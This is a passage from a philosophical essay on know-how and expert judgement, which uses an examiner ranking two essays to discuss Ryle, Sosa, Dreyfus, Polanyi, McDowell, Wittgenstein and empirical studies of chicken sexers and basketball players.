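A person might understand a standard without using it, so Löwenstein also requires what he calls responsible control. Someone with this control assesses her own performance and its circumstances, and acts on that assessment in order to perform well. Ryle describes how a learner gradually takes over his coach's job and becomes his own referee, ready to blow the whistle but seldom doing so. The assessment can come before, during or after the performance, and it can be automatic. For example, an examiner might notice, after giving a run of high marks, that all of those scripts opened with a joke, and reread them.

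She also has to recognise the performance as her own. Löwenstein imagines watching a man on a monitor without realising that the man is himself, filmed by a hidden camera. He might see exactly what the man is doing wrong, but he couldn't use this to correct himself until he realised who it was. An examiner who deplores her colleagues' weakness for cleverness may likewise not realise that she shares it.

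Benjamin Elzinga reads Ryle in much the same way. In *Self-Regulation and Knowledge How* (2016), he argues that a person knows how to do something if she reliably meets its norms and does so responsibly, and that this responsibility supplies a kind of warrant. In *Intellectualizing know how* (2021), he describes regulating an ability as being disposed to adjust to error and respond to feedback. Regulating sophisticated human abilities often takes knowledge of facts, but he thinks that rats and honeybees know how to find their way around, and that it is at best an open question whether they know any facts.

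Löwenstein (2019), in *Concepts and Action*, replies that the bees may have only bare control. A creature with bare control corrects what it does without understanding it as better or worse, and he would call that a mere ability, however impressive. This part of the dispute hardly affects the examiner, since her verdict that B is better can already be true or false. Elzinga's point about feedback affects her more, because a baker can taste the loaf, but nobody ever tells the examiner that B really was the better essay. Her only checks are rereading and colleagues who disagree with her.

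Löwenstein also raises a difficulty for his account that is especially pressing for judges. If knowing how to do something requires being able to assess it, then the examiner, who knows how to assess essays, must also be able to assess assessments. That ability is a competence too, so she seems to need another ability to assess how she exercises it, and so on.

His answer draws on the idea that concepts can apply to their own use. The examiner, for example, might check her preference for B by asking whether her reasons for it are good, and she already tells good reasons from bad when she marks essays. So she may not need a second ability to check her judgement. But if she uses the same ability for both, any blind spot in her marking will also be there in her checking.

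### Facts about ways of doing things

Intellectualists have to say which facts a person with know-how knows. In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson propose that a person knows how to do something if three conditions hold.

1. There is a way for her to do it.
2. She knows, of that way, that it is a way for her to do it.
3. She grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

Stanley and Williamson include the third condition because of people like Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle. A friend points at a man riding past and tells her, correctly, that *that* is a way for her to ride one. Hannah now knows this fact, but she still doesn't know how to ride. They compare her with a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire and doesn't realise that they are his own. He knows the right fact, but not in a way that would lead him to put out the fire. The man in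 front of Löwenstein's monitor is in much the same position.

This view explains why Sally didn't know how to escape an avalanche even though she made the right motions. She didn't know that they were a way to escape one. The view also fits Stanley and Williamson's claim that an expert pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. Löwenstein replies that "knows how to" has two related meanings, and that the pianist has kept the understanding, which is only part of full know-how.

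Intellectualists can say that the examiner knows that a certain way of reading essays is a way to find the better one. She needn't be able to describe it or think about it as she reads, just as Ginet needn't think about the doorknob when he opens a door.

Stanley and Williamson's later paper *Skill* (2017) suggests a different answer, which suits judges better. They argue that being skilled at something is being disposed to acquire the knowledge that guides one in doing it. On this view, a skilled examiner is someone who, given A and B, tends to come to know which is better. That seems true, but an opponent could accept it too, and it doesn't explain why she comes to know this when her colleague doesn't.

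The most common complaint about intellectualism concerns the third condition. If Hannah will grasp the fact in a practical way only when she can ride, then her ability seems to explain her riding and the fact seems to add nothing. Carlotta Pavese, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, tries to answer this in *Practical Senses* (2015) by comparing a practical way of grasping a method to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that a particular machine can carry out. The instruction "fold in the egg whites" is complete for a cook who can fold and useless to one who can't, though both are reading about the same method. The comparison explains how two people can know one method in different ways. But nobody has written down the basic operations for judging an essay, and "see whether the argument works" looks more like the whole task than a part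 of it.

Recent work on Ryle suggests that the two sides may be closer than they seem. Ryle described a skater who keeps to the edge because he knows that the ice is thin. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, agrees with Kremer and John Hyman that on Ryle's view, knowing a fact is being able to act, think or feel in the light of it. Longworth uses an example of Jennifer Hornsby's to show how this differs from merely having a true belief. Edmund's friend tells him that the ice in the middle of the pond is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is and just wants to keep him away from there. The ice is in fact thin, and Edmund keeps to the edge, but not because it is thin.

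Suppose, similarly, that a colleague who has read neither essay but likes B's author tells the examiner that B is better. She believes him and puts B first. Her belief and her ranking are both correct, but neither has anything to do with B's merits. If Ryle is right about factual knowledge, an examiner who does know that B is better can mark it, defend it and recommend it because it is better. Knowing the fact would then include much of what Ryle's followers wanted from know-how. Longworth is more interested in whether knowledge is also, fundamentally, a capacity for moments of conscious awareness of a fact, as the Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson held. He thinks that Ryle's view leaves room for such moments, and that Ryle gave no good reason to prefer it to Cook Wilson's.

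### Success that comes from competence

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa distinguishes three things that can be true of an archer's shot. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows her skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Suppose she shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target due to the second gust rather than her skill.

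Sosa thinks knowledge is belief that is apt in this sense. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard, whom Löwenstein quotes, have a similar view of know-how. They say that a person has to succeed through her ability, not just have the ability and also succeed.

An examiner's verdict can be apt too, if she ranks B above A correctly because she is competent at ranking essays. The verdict she took from the colleague who liked the candidate was accurate but not apt, even if she could have got it right by reading the scripts.

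Good archers also judge which shots to take. In his later work, Sosa describes a huntress who has to decide whether a target is within her range before she shoots. He regards a shot as better still if she competently judges that it will succeed and is guided by that judgement in taking it. An archer who can't tell a safe shot from a hopeless one may hit the target through skill, but she is partly lucky to have taken a shot she could make.

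An examiner can choose which of her judgements to rely on if she knows which pairs of essays she can rank. Suppose two examiners each rank 100 pairs and get 80 right. One of them flags 20 pairs as too close to call, and 15 of her 20 mistakes are among those. She ranks 75 of the other 80 pairs correctly, or about 94 per cent. If the other examiner can't tell his doubtful cases from the rest, his colleagues have to treat each of his verdicts as 80 per cent reliable. The two are equally good at ranking essays, but a department with a few spare hours for second marking would benefit far more from the first examiner, because it could spend those hours on the pairs she flagged.

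It is harder to say when a success comes *from* a competence. Sally exercised a competence in the avalanche, since she made proper swimming motions, and she escaped because of them. Sosa would presumably say that this was a competence to swim, not to escape avalanches. But then he has to say which competence a success must come from, and in what way. In a passage Löwenstein quotes, Sosa says that a person with a competence reliably succeeds when she tries, and that this must happen "in the right way". Löwenstein would say that the right way is through her understanding of the standard. If Sosa accepted that, they would have little left to disagree about.

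### The shopping list

So far a performance has counted as a mistake if it fell short of a standard, but it can also fall short of what the person meant to do. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a well-known example. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective Wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

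For Anscombe, the mistake is in the performance if the mismatch between the shopping list and what was bought is the only thing wrong. But the list might also have been a bad one, perhaps because margarine would have made a better cake. So someone who has made something can ask both whether it is what he meant to make and whether it is any good, and the answers can differ.

| | Good | Not good |
|---|---|---|
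| **What the baker meant to make** | She plans a light sponge and bakes one. | She plans a cake with six spoons of salt and bakes it. |
| **Not what she meant to make** | She forgets the baking powder and gets a flat, rich cake that people prefer. | Her sponge collapses into a paste. |

The baker is usually the best authority on the first question because she knows what she was trying to do, but this gives her no advantage on the second. Perhaps the candidate who wrote B meant to cover both sides but got carried away, and left the exam thinking he had ruined it. The examiner can see that B is good without knowing any of this.

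Anscombe's example also applies to the rubric on which A beat B. If the department had given the rubric to the candidates as instructions, it would have been like the shopping list, and B's failure to cover both sides would have been a mistake in the essay. But the rubric was meant only to identify the better essay, so it is more like the detective's record. If B is better and scores lower on the rubric, the mistake is in the rubric.

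The examiner's verdict, too, is like the detective's record, since it is wrong if it doesn't fit the essays. But giving a verdict is also an action, so she can fail in the shopper's way as well. If she means to give B 18 marks and writes down 81, there is nothing wrong with her judgement of the essay. Responsible control requires her to catch both kinds of mistake. To catch a slip of the pen, she only has to remember what she meant to write, but she also needs to catch a verdict she meant to give and shouldn't have.

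### Two examiners

Ruth ranks essays correctly but can't say why. When asked about essay B, she says it is just better. Dennis can recite every criterion on the rubric, including the notes and exceptions, but he ranks essays badly.

The simplest view is that Ruth has all the know-how there is to have. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) defends, with qualifications, the traditional claim that knowing how to do something is being able to do it. Ruth can rank essays, so on this view she knows how to rank them.

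On Löwenstein's account, the answer depends on what else she can do. She may be able to point to the paragraph that makes B better, even if she can only say "this bit". She may go back to scripts she marked when she was tired and change some of the marks. In that case she is like the sailor boy, and it doesn't matter that she can't explain her verdicts. But if the verdicts just come to her, and she would keep giving them in the same way even if they started to be wrong, she has what Löwenstein calls a mere ability. He compares such abilities to the reflexes of a newborn baby, who will hold its breath and make rough swimming motions under water without knowing how to swim.

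That may seem harsh on someone who is always right, and a department that only wanted a correct ranking would have no complaint. But it would have reason to worry if the essays changed. If candidates started to imitate B, an examiner who could notice her own mistakes might adjust, while the other Ruth would carry on as before. Still, people who think know-how is just ability can agree with all this and say that the other Ruth has a useful ability with narrow limits. Once both sides have described what she can and can't do, they may have little left to argue about except whether to call it know-how.

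An intellectualist can say that Ruth knows that her way of reading is a way to find the better essay, though she can only think of it as "this way". But if she believes that she is guessing, the intellectualist may have to deny that she knows how to rank essays at all, because people don't normally count as knowing something that they don't believe. Sosa discusses a similar case in *Judgment and Agency* (2015). A man having his eyes tested reaches a line of letters so small that he thinks he is guessing, yet he gets them right year after year. Sosa allows that the man has a low grade of knowledge, though he has no competent view about whether his answers are likely to be right. Ruth would be in the same position, which seems a fairer description of her than saying that she knows nothing.

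Nobody thinks that Dennis knows how to rank essays, but intellectualists have the most explaining to do, because he knows so many facts. I think they would do better to say that he is ignorant of other facts than to say that he doesn't grasp these ones in a practical way. He knows that an essay may leave out one side if it shows the question to be confused, but he doesn't know that B shows this. This reply doesn't depend on practical modes of presentation, but it implies that the facts separating Dennis from a good examiner are mostly about particular essays, and he couldn't learn those by studying the rubric further.

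Löwenstein has to say that Dennis doesn't understand the standard, since he can't assess essays by it. But Dennis might be far better than Ruth at explaining to first-year students why philosophers care about covering both sides. It seems more accurate to say that he understands the criteria but can't recognise what meets them.

Sosa's account allows that Dennis might know he ranks badly, and so have the kind of judgement about his own attempts that Ruth lacks. He would then pass the scripts to Ruth, who might well pass them back if she thought she was only guessing.

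## Can an expert recognise quality without applying criteria?

Some philosophers would say that Ruth, who ranks essays correctly but can't say why, judges just as an expert does. On their view, an experienced judge perceives how good a result is, much as most people can see that a friend is angry without first checking individual features of his face. They think criteria are for people who can't yet perceive quality this way.

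This view often runs together three claims.

1. When the examiner judges an essay, she consults no criteria.
2. She couldn't state the criteria that separate good essays from bad ones.
3. Nobody could state them fully, at least in terms that a novice could apply.

An expert might not think of any criteria as she reads, she might be unable to state them, or it might be that nobody could state them. The first can be true without the second, since an examiner who marked with a rubric for ten years may never think of it now but still be able to recite it. The second can be true without the third, since Ryle's sailor boy can't describe his knots but manuals contain descriptions of them. The third can be true without the first, since an examiner might check every script against an incomplete list even if no list captured the standard. The only implication between them is that if nobody could state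 the criteria, she couldn't either.

### From novice to expert

Much of the first claim's influence comes from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an operations researcher at Berkeley. In a 1980 report for the United States Air Force, and later in *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages in learning a skill. Driving is one of their own examples, and the last column applies the stages to marking.

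| Stage | Driver | Examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a speed the instructor has set | Gives a mark for each side the essay mentions |
| Advanced beginner | Also goes by the sound of the engine | Also notices padding |
| Competent | Decides to concentrate on speed in a bend and forget the gears | Decides that argument matters most for this question, and reads for that |
| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then works out whether to brake | Sees that an essay is unusually good, then works out its mark |
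| Expert | Eases off the accelerator without deciding to | Sees what mark the essay deserves |

The novice's rules refer only to things that a person can recognise without experience, such as the reading on a speedometer. According to the Dreyfus brothers, a learner who keeps relying on such rules will not progress beyond competence. To go further, she has to stop relying on them and care how things turn out, so that she gradually learns from her successes and failures to respond to whole situations.

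Hubert Dreyfus denied that experts still follow the rules and have just stopped noticing. As Thornton (2010) explains in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, Dreyfus thought that this kind of skilled activity had no propositional content, not even unspoken content.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He could hardly have been working through maxims of strategy at the same time. But he was only one player, and the result doesn't show how much better he would have played without the sums, or what masters do when they have more time.

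Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing and that this usually doesn't harm their performance. But Sian Beilock and colleagues found in 2002 that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they monitored their swing than when they listened for a tone. Montero replies that experiments like this make people attend to something they would normally ignore, so the results may only show that an unfamiliar kind of attention is distracting.

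In *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016), Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose a compromise in which automatic and deliberate control work together. As people become more skilled, they need to attend less to the details of what they are doing, so they can think about what the situation demands, and they concentrate harder when it gets difficult. On this account, the examiner wouldn't have to think about the grammar of Essay B, but she might think hard about whether it is fair to the two parties and whether she is falling for its cleverness.

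The Dreyfus brothers could accept some of this. They claimed that experts don't make decisions when things are going normally, and they allowed that an expert with time to spare may reflect on her intuitions. But then the first claim is much more plausible for the fortieth competent essay on the ship than for scripts like B.

Medicine provides similar cases. Thornton draws on a study in which Andrew Smith, Catherine Pope and colleagues observed and interviewed anaesthetists. In one case two formal guidelines conflicted, and a clinician had to judge which to follow. In another, a student proposed following a standard guideline, but a more experienced anaesthetist overruled it because of something they recognised about that patient. These clinicians knew the guidelines and also knew when to set them aside. Thornton objects that if knowing when to set guidelines aside were as mindless as Dreyfus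 suggests, it would be hard to see how this ability and general medical knowledge could inform each other.

Thornton prefers John McDowell's view that people can use concepts in responding to a particular case even if nobody can give a general account of what those concepts contain. On this view, the examiner could judge B without consulting any criteria and still be thinking about fairness, confusion and argument as she read.

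### Dissatisfaction and fit

An examiner who consults no criteria must still differ in some way from Ryle's circus seal, which also responds correctly without consulting any. Erik Rietveld, whose craftsman works without being guided by rules, thinks the difference lies partly in what skilled people feel. He takes an example from Wittgenstein's lectures on aesthetics, in which someone looks at a door and finds it too low. This person is dissatisfied with the door's height from the start, rather than feeling uneasy and then looking for the cause, and he wants it raised. Rietveld calls this *directed discontent*. A craftsman feels it because he has learned a shared practice, and it moves him to alter his work until it looks right.

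The examiner can't alter the essays, but she might have a similar reaction, such as wanting to cut a page from Essay A and leave Essay B alone.

Feelings of this kind depend on what a person is trying to do, as Giromini and Mondaca (2024) point out in *La normatividad del saber-cómo*. Suppose a few lumps of flour are floating in a bowl of water. Someone making bread will feel that the mixture needs more flour, while someone making paste may feel that it is almost ready. Giromini and Mondaca use this example against Dreyfus and others who say that the world itself invites a skilled person to act. They also object that Rietveld's talk of what people feel doesn't help to explain how one person's actions are subject to the standards of a social practice.

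The examiner's feeling about B also depends on whether she reads it as an exam answer or as a piece of philosophy, and she can't use that feeling to decide how she ought to read it.

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Hannah Ginsborg proposes a sense of "ought" that is more basic than discontent. She describes a child who has learned to recite the even numbers but doesn't yet have the idea of adding two. After "40" the child says "42", and takes this to be what she ought to say, given what came before. The child isn't applying a rule, because she hasn't grasped one, and Ginsborg calls the "ought" primitive because it doesn't depend on one.

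Ginsborg replies to Kripke's sceptic that someone adding 68 and 57 can take "125" to be the fitting answer without first settling what they meant by "+". On her view, meaning plus consists partly in being disposed to give such answers with this sense that they fit.

If Ginsborg is right, the first claim is at least coherent. On her account, Ruth could consult no criteria and still be doing more than reacting, because she takes her verdicts to be appropriate to the essays. But Wittgenstein's pupil presumably had the same sense of fit when he wrote 1004 after 1000. So this sense may be part of what makes Ruth a judge, but it isn't enough to make her a good judge.

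### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi is the best-known source for the second claim. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he discusses connoisseurs such as wine-tasters and tea-blenders, and argues that physicians need the same kind of ability. He describes a medical student watching a specialist discuss X-rays of diseased lungs. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects that the experts are making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening he begins to see the lungs, and eventually the signs of disease. Polanyi thinks people learn this sort of skill from one another's example, because nobody has instructions that could replace the examples. He later summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell".

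None of this supports the third claim, as Polanyi's example of a cyclist shows. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side stays up by steering towards that side. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at half the speed the curve has to be four times as sharp. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, yet Polanyi can state it and describes them as observing it. He also says that knowing it wouldn't help anyone learn to ride, since nobody could do the calculation in time.

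So a rule can fit what a skilled person does even if she can't state it and couldn't use it if told. Polanyi thought that science and industry kept connoisseurs on only where nobody had yet managed to replace them with a measurement, so he didn't assume they were irreplaceable.

### Day-old chicks

Philosophers often use the chicken sexer as an example of an expert who can't say how she judges. Egg producers need to separate male chicks from females as soon as possible, but the comb that distinguishes a rooster doesn't appear for about a month. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday* repeats a story from Horsey's paper, in which a sexer remembers a colleague telling him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

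In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the experts were looking at. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years, and asked him to circle the critical area in 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. The area was a swelling about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

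They then wrote a one-page instruction on how to find the bead and judge its shape, which took about a minute to read. It described a male's bead as looking round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's as looking flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The subjects were 36 students and staff at two universities who had no experience of sexing chicks. They sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that nine were male and nine female. Only those at one university then read the instruction, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a different order. Nobody learned how well they had done the first time. Five professionals, who had worked full time for 24 years on average, also judged the pictures.

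| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instruction | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The paper gives two different sizes for the group without the instruction: half of the 36 people, and 16 people. Biederman and Shiffrar also assigned the instruction by university rather than at random, but the groups started out level, so this is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

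The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types. Professionals working with live birds are right more than 98 per cent of the time, and they can vary the pressure on the bead and watch it change shape. The novices had no practice in handling chicks, so the test does not show that they could outdo professionals with live birds after a minute's reading. Even so, when Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how common each type is in real flocks, the professionals scored 84.1 per cent and the instructed novices 89.8.

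The pattern of mistakes is more revealing than the totals. A correlation of 1 would mean that a picture's difficulty for one group exactly predicted its difficulty for the other, and 0 would mean that it predicted nothing. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' results was 0.21 before the novices read the instruction and 0.82 afterwards. The two groups now tended to get the same pictures wrong, which suggests that they were relying on much the same information.

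None of the professionals remembered seeing a diagram like the ones in the instruction. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and they estimated that it took them 2.4 months on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy. An expert's silence is therefore poor evidence that there is nothing to state, because someone else may find a criterion by watching her and asking where she looks. (The sexers weren't entirely silent, since some called males "round" and females "pointy".)

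The experiment is less informative about the first claim. The sexers said they looked for the bead, but also that they matched birds to "types", and one reported 45 types of each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar think this matching is probably necessary for rare birds whose beads don't show the usual contrast. So the sexers may have used the rule in the instruction for ordinary birds and memories of earlier birds for the rest. Or they may have used memories throughout, and the rule may just describe what most of the remembered birds had in common.

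There is also an obstacle to doing the same for essays. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open and look at its sex organs. A department that thought it had found the equivalent of the bead could test this only against its examiners' verdicts.

### Delicate and insipid

Frank Sibley's argument, unlike Polanyi's, is about what anyone could state. *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) distinguishes two kinds of remark about art. Anybody with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a painting is mostly pale blue or that a novel has many characters, but it takes taste to see that the painting is serene or that the characters never come to life. By taste Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a personal preference. He argues that no set of remarks of the first kind can guarantee that a remark of the second kind is true.

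He contrasts aesthetic words with "intelligent". No single ability is common to all intelligent people, but being able to master facts, follow complicated instructions and solve chess problems all count in favour. If someone can do enough things like this, nobody can deny that she is intelligent. "Delicate" doesn't work this way. A vase that is pale, slim and gently curved may be delicate, but it may instead be insipid, because delicate and insipid things typically have almost the same features. A regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

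Sibley thinks a vase is delicate because of its visible features, and a good critic can often point to the ones responsible, so taste isn't mysterious. Some features also rule a quality out. A painting can't be garish if all its colours are pale pastels. His claim is about what a person would have to admit on being told the features, so it allows for a list that picks out delicate vases most of the time.

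He was not writing about overall merit either. In *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (2001) he distinguishes aesthetic judgements from verdicts, which are purely evaluative, and says that nobody can establish the truth of an aesthetic judgement mechanically or by appeal to rules. "B is better than A" is a verdict, so his argument applies more naturally to some of the examiner's reasons for it, such as that B is elegant and A is lifeless.

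It isn't obvious whether "good philosophy essay" works more like "delicate" or more like "intelligent". Suppose an essay finds an ambiguity that everyone else has missed, shows that each party relies on a different meaning, and answers the best objection to this reading. As such points accumulate, a colleague who still denies that the essay is good will seem not to understand what philosophy essays are for. This suggests that the phrase works more like "intelligent". But a clerk couldn't check any of these points, so there might be criteria for good essays that only examiners could apply. In that case, the third claim would be true as stated, but it would be misleading to say that nobody can put the standard into words.

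### What the kind person sees

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) defends the third claim for virtue. He argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity, a sort of perception, to what kindness requires in a situation. This sensitivity must cover more than other people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact about a decision is that one person has a right to it, rather than that it will upset another, and somebody who missed this wouldn't do the right thing. McDowell concludes that kindness requires fairness and, by the same reasoning, all the other virtues. A complete code of kindness would therefore have to deal correctly with every mixture of considerations that could arise.

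He thinks no code could do this. However carefully someone wrote down her moral outlook, she would meet cases in which applying the code mechanically seemed wrong to her. This needn't mean she had changed her mind, because her view may never have fitted a formula.

McDowell offers little direct argument for this, since he thinks that an unprejudiced reader will find it obvious. He spends much longer on the prejudice that people can't judge consistently unless a formula guides them. His reply relies on Wittgenstein's example of the pupil. Even someone who writes out the "+2" series depends on a sense, shared with other people, of what counts as going on in the same way. If judging without a formula also depends on such a sense, that is no reason to deny that such judgements can be right or wrong. This removes an objection to the third claim but can't establish it, because "+2" is itself a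 perfectly good formula.

McDowell also points out that a pupil who sees a few examples and hears some talk about them can then deal with new cases. If she did this by grasping a universal formula that nobody had told her, she would have had to guess it from very little. McDowell finds it more plausible that the teaching changes which similarities she notices. He may well be right, but that doesn't show that there is no formula. Trainee chicken sexers also learned from examples and corrections, yet a short rule could capture much of their skill.

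His premises about virtue matter a good deal when someone applies the argument to essays. He assumes that a virtue leads only to right conduct, so one wrong answer is enough to show that a code doesn't capture it. Most departments would be very happy with a rubric that agreed with the best examiners on 95 out of 100 pairs of essays, but it would fail by that standard.

McDowell's account does describe the disagreement over B well. He says that when a courageous person has reason to stand firm, the danger is "silenced", so that for the moment it gives her no reason at all to run away. She doesn't weigh it against her reason for standing firm. The examiner might similarly say that in this essay the omission is no fault at all, rather than a fault that B's insight makes up for. If so, the department was mistaken to look for the right weight for its last criterion, because any weight above zero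 counts the omission against B.

If her colleague disagrees, she may end up telling him that he just isn't seeing it, but McDowell thinks she can say more. She can describe the essay in a way that brings out what she noticed, or remind him why examiners wanted both sides covered. McDowell counts such arguments as appeals to reason, even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does. He adds that seeing a case rightly can take effort, and that the answer may not be clear to a good judge at first. McDowell therefore doesn't support the first claim.

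### Rules that form no system

Near the end of Part II, section xi, of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether there is "expert judgment" about whether people's expressions of feeling are genuine. He has just pointed out that people with normal sight generally agree about colours, whereas someone who is sure that a man isn't pretending may be unable to convince a person who is unsure. He still says that some people judge better than others, and that those who know human beings better will generally make more accurate predictions.

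Some people can learn this, he says, through experience rather than by taking a course. A teacher can give them the right tip from time to time. They learn correct judgements, not a technique. He adds that "there are also rules, but they do not form a system". Only experienced people can apply these rules correctly, unlike rules for calculating.

He gives no examples of the rules. One might be that a forced smile doesn't reach the eyes, and another that shy people can look insincere when they are most in earnest. Both are worth knowing, but there are many smiles that neither helps us judge. And when a shy man's smile doesn't reach his eyes, the first rule suggests that it is forced and the second that it may be sincere. A third rule might settle that case, but it would have gaps and conflicts of its own. It takes experience to know which rule matters with this man.

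Guter (2023), in *Music as Knowledge of Human Beings*, takes the passage to describe a skill, knowing how rather than knowing that. This fits what Wittgenstein says about learning. But Guter also says that nobody can recognise or describe human expressions by rules. This goes further than the passage, since Wittgenstein allows that experienced people apply rules here. Guter's other claim, that people can't learn this knowledge from fixed rules, is closer to the text. Appelqvist (2023), in *Wittgenstein and Aesthetics*, argues more generally that the *Investigations* appeals to a non-conceptual kind of understanding to complement the kind that people express by stating rules, so rules keep a role on that reading too.

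Wittgenstein calls some of the evidence in these cases "imponderable", including subtleties of glance, gesture and tone. He says he may recognise a loving look as genuine and be quite unable to describe how it differs from a pretended one. That is the second claim, but he is careful not to make the third. He says the problem isn't a lack of words, because people could introduce new ones, and a very talented painter might be able to show the difference in pictures.

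An examiner's rules of thumb seem much like Wittgenstein's rules. She may tell a new colleague to be suspicious of candidates who call the question confused in their first sentence, and to forgive a clumsy opening if the candidate is working something out. These tips are criteria of a sort, and she may well have them in mind when she reads B. They would be of little use to the clerk, and couldn't be used to calculate a total.

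Wittgenstein also expects imponderable evidence to have consequences that people can weigh. Such evidence might convince someone that a picture is genuine, and documents might later confirm that it is. The examiner can't expect similar confirmation about B.

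## Who is competent to judge results, and what makes a verdict correct?

Nobody can check directly whether Essay B is good, so the examiner's colleagues have to decide how far to trust her. They might ask whether she can write good philosophy herself. They might also ask whether other good judges agree with her, but then they need some way to tell who the good judges are.

### Must a judge be able to do the work?

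Ryle thought that a judge needs some competence in the work she judges, because performing and understanding a performance are "merely different exercises of knowledge of the tricks of the same trade". Bela Karolyi, the gymnastics coach, is a counterexample. Löwenstein objects more generally that teachers have to assess their pupils' attempts, so if Ryle were right, nobody could teach something well without being able to do it. Editors are a problem for Ryle too, since an editor may see that a novel's third chapter should come first but be unable to write a chapter.

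Ryle might reply that the editor has a little of the novelist's competence. He may be right, but if a little is enough, his claim doesn't help a publisher decide whom to hire. It is more useful to ask what people learn from doing the work that they couldn't learn by watching and discussing it.

In 2002, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff, distinguished contributory expertise, which a person needs to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language. Collins had become fluent by spending years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He could follow their arguments and ask sensible questions, but he couldn't have built a detector. He and Evans think this fluency takes long conversation with people who do the work, and that nobody can get it from books.

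To test for it, they adapted the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed for machines in 1950. A judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. In experiments that Collins, Evans and colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal vision mostly failed to pick them out. People without perfect pitch were much worse at pretending to have it. The researchers expected this difference, because colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about red and green, whereas most people seldom hear anyone discuss what it is like to have perfect pitch.

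Collins also took a test of this kind. He and a specialist answered seven questions about gravitational waves, and nine physicists in the field compared their answers. Seven couldn't decide who the specialist was, and two thought it was Collins.

He was only one person, and he had to answer questions, not judge anyone's work. Still, people who assess scientific papers and grant applications often come from a neighbouring specialty, and Collins and Evans think they rely on interactional expertise. If so, a person can competently referee experiments she couldn't perform.

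The distinction is harder to draw in philosophy, where most of the work is talking and writing. Someone who could discuss B with its author, raise good objections and see which replies worked would already be doing philosophy. This would explain why Ryle's claim seems right about commentators on Plato, though it is wrong about gymnastics coaches.

### Players, coaches and journalists

Talking and watching may not be enough to make someone a competent judge when the evidence is in how a body moves. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed people clips of a professional taking free throws and asked whether the ball would go in. The subjects were ten players from the Italian professional league, five coaches and five sports journalists who watched about as much basketball as the players did, and ten students who had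 never played.

The researchers cut off each of 12 throws at ten points, the earliest 426 milliseconds after it began and the latest when the ball was close to the basket. Each person therefore gave 120 answers, which could be "in", "out" or "I don't know".

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
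| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists got no more right than the novices, to any degree that chance couldn't explain, at any length of clip. The players were already ahead before the ball left the thrower's hand, at 781 milliseconds, so they were presumably reading his movements. (The last column flatters the novices, who often waited until they could see the ball in flight.)

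A second experiment suggests how the players did it. Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the part of each watcher's brain that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in his hand and forearm responded. When the clip stopped just as the ball left the thrower's hand, only the players had a hand muscle that responded more to throws that were going to miss. That muscle moves the little finger, and at that moment only the angle of the thrower's little finger distinguished the misses from the successful throws.

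Aglioti and colleagues conclude that seeing without doing isn't enough for excellence. But the coaches were former players who had stopped about nine years earlier on average, so the study didn't compare people who had played with people who never had. The professionals may also have reached the top partly because they were already good at reading movements. Predicting whether a throw will go in is also different from judging whether it is a good throw, because a clumsy one can bounce in. A coach who did badly on this test might still be the best person to tell a player what to change.

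### Poor performers as judges

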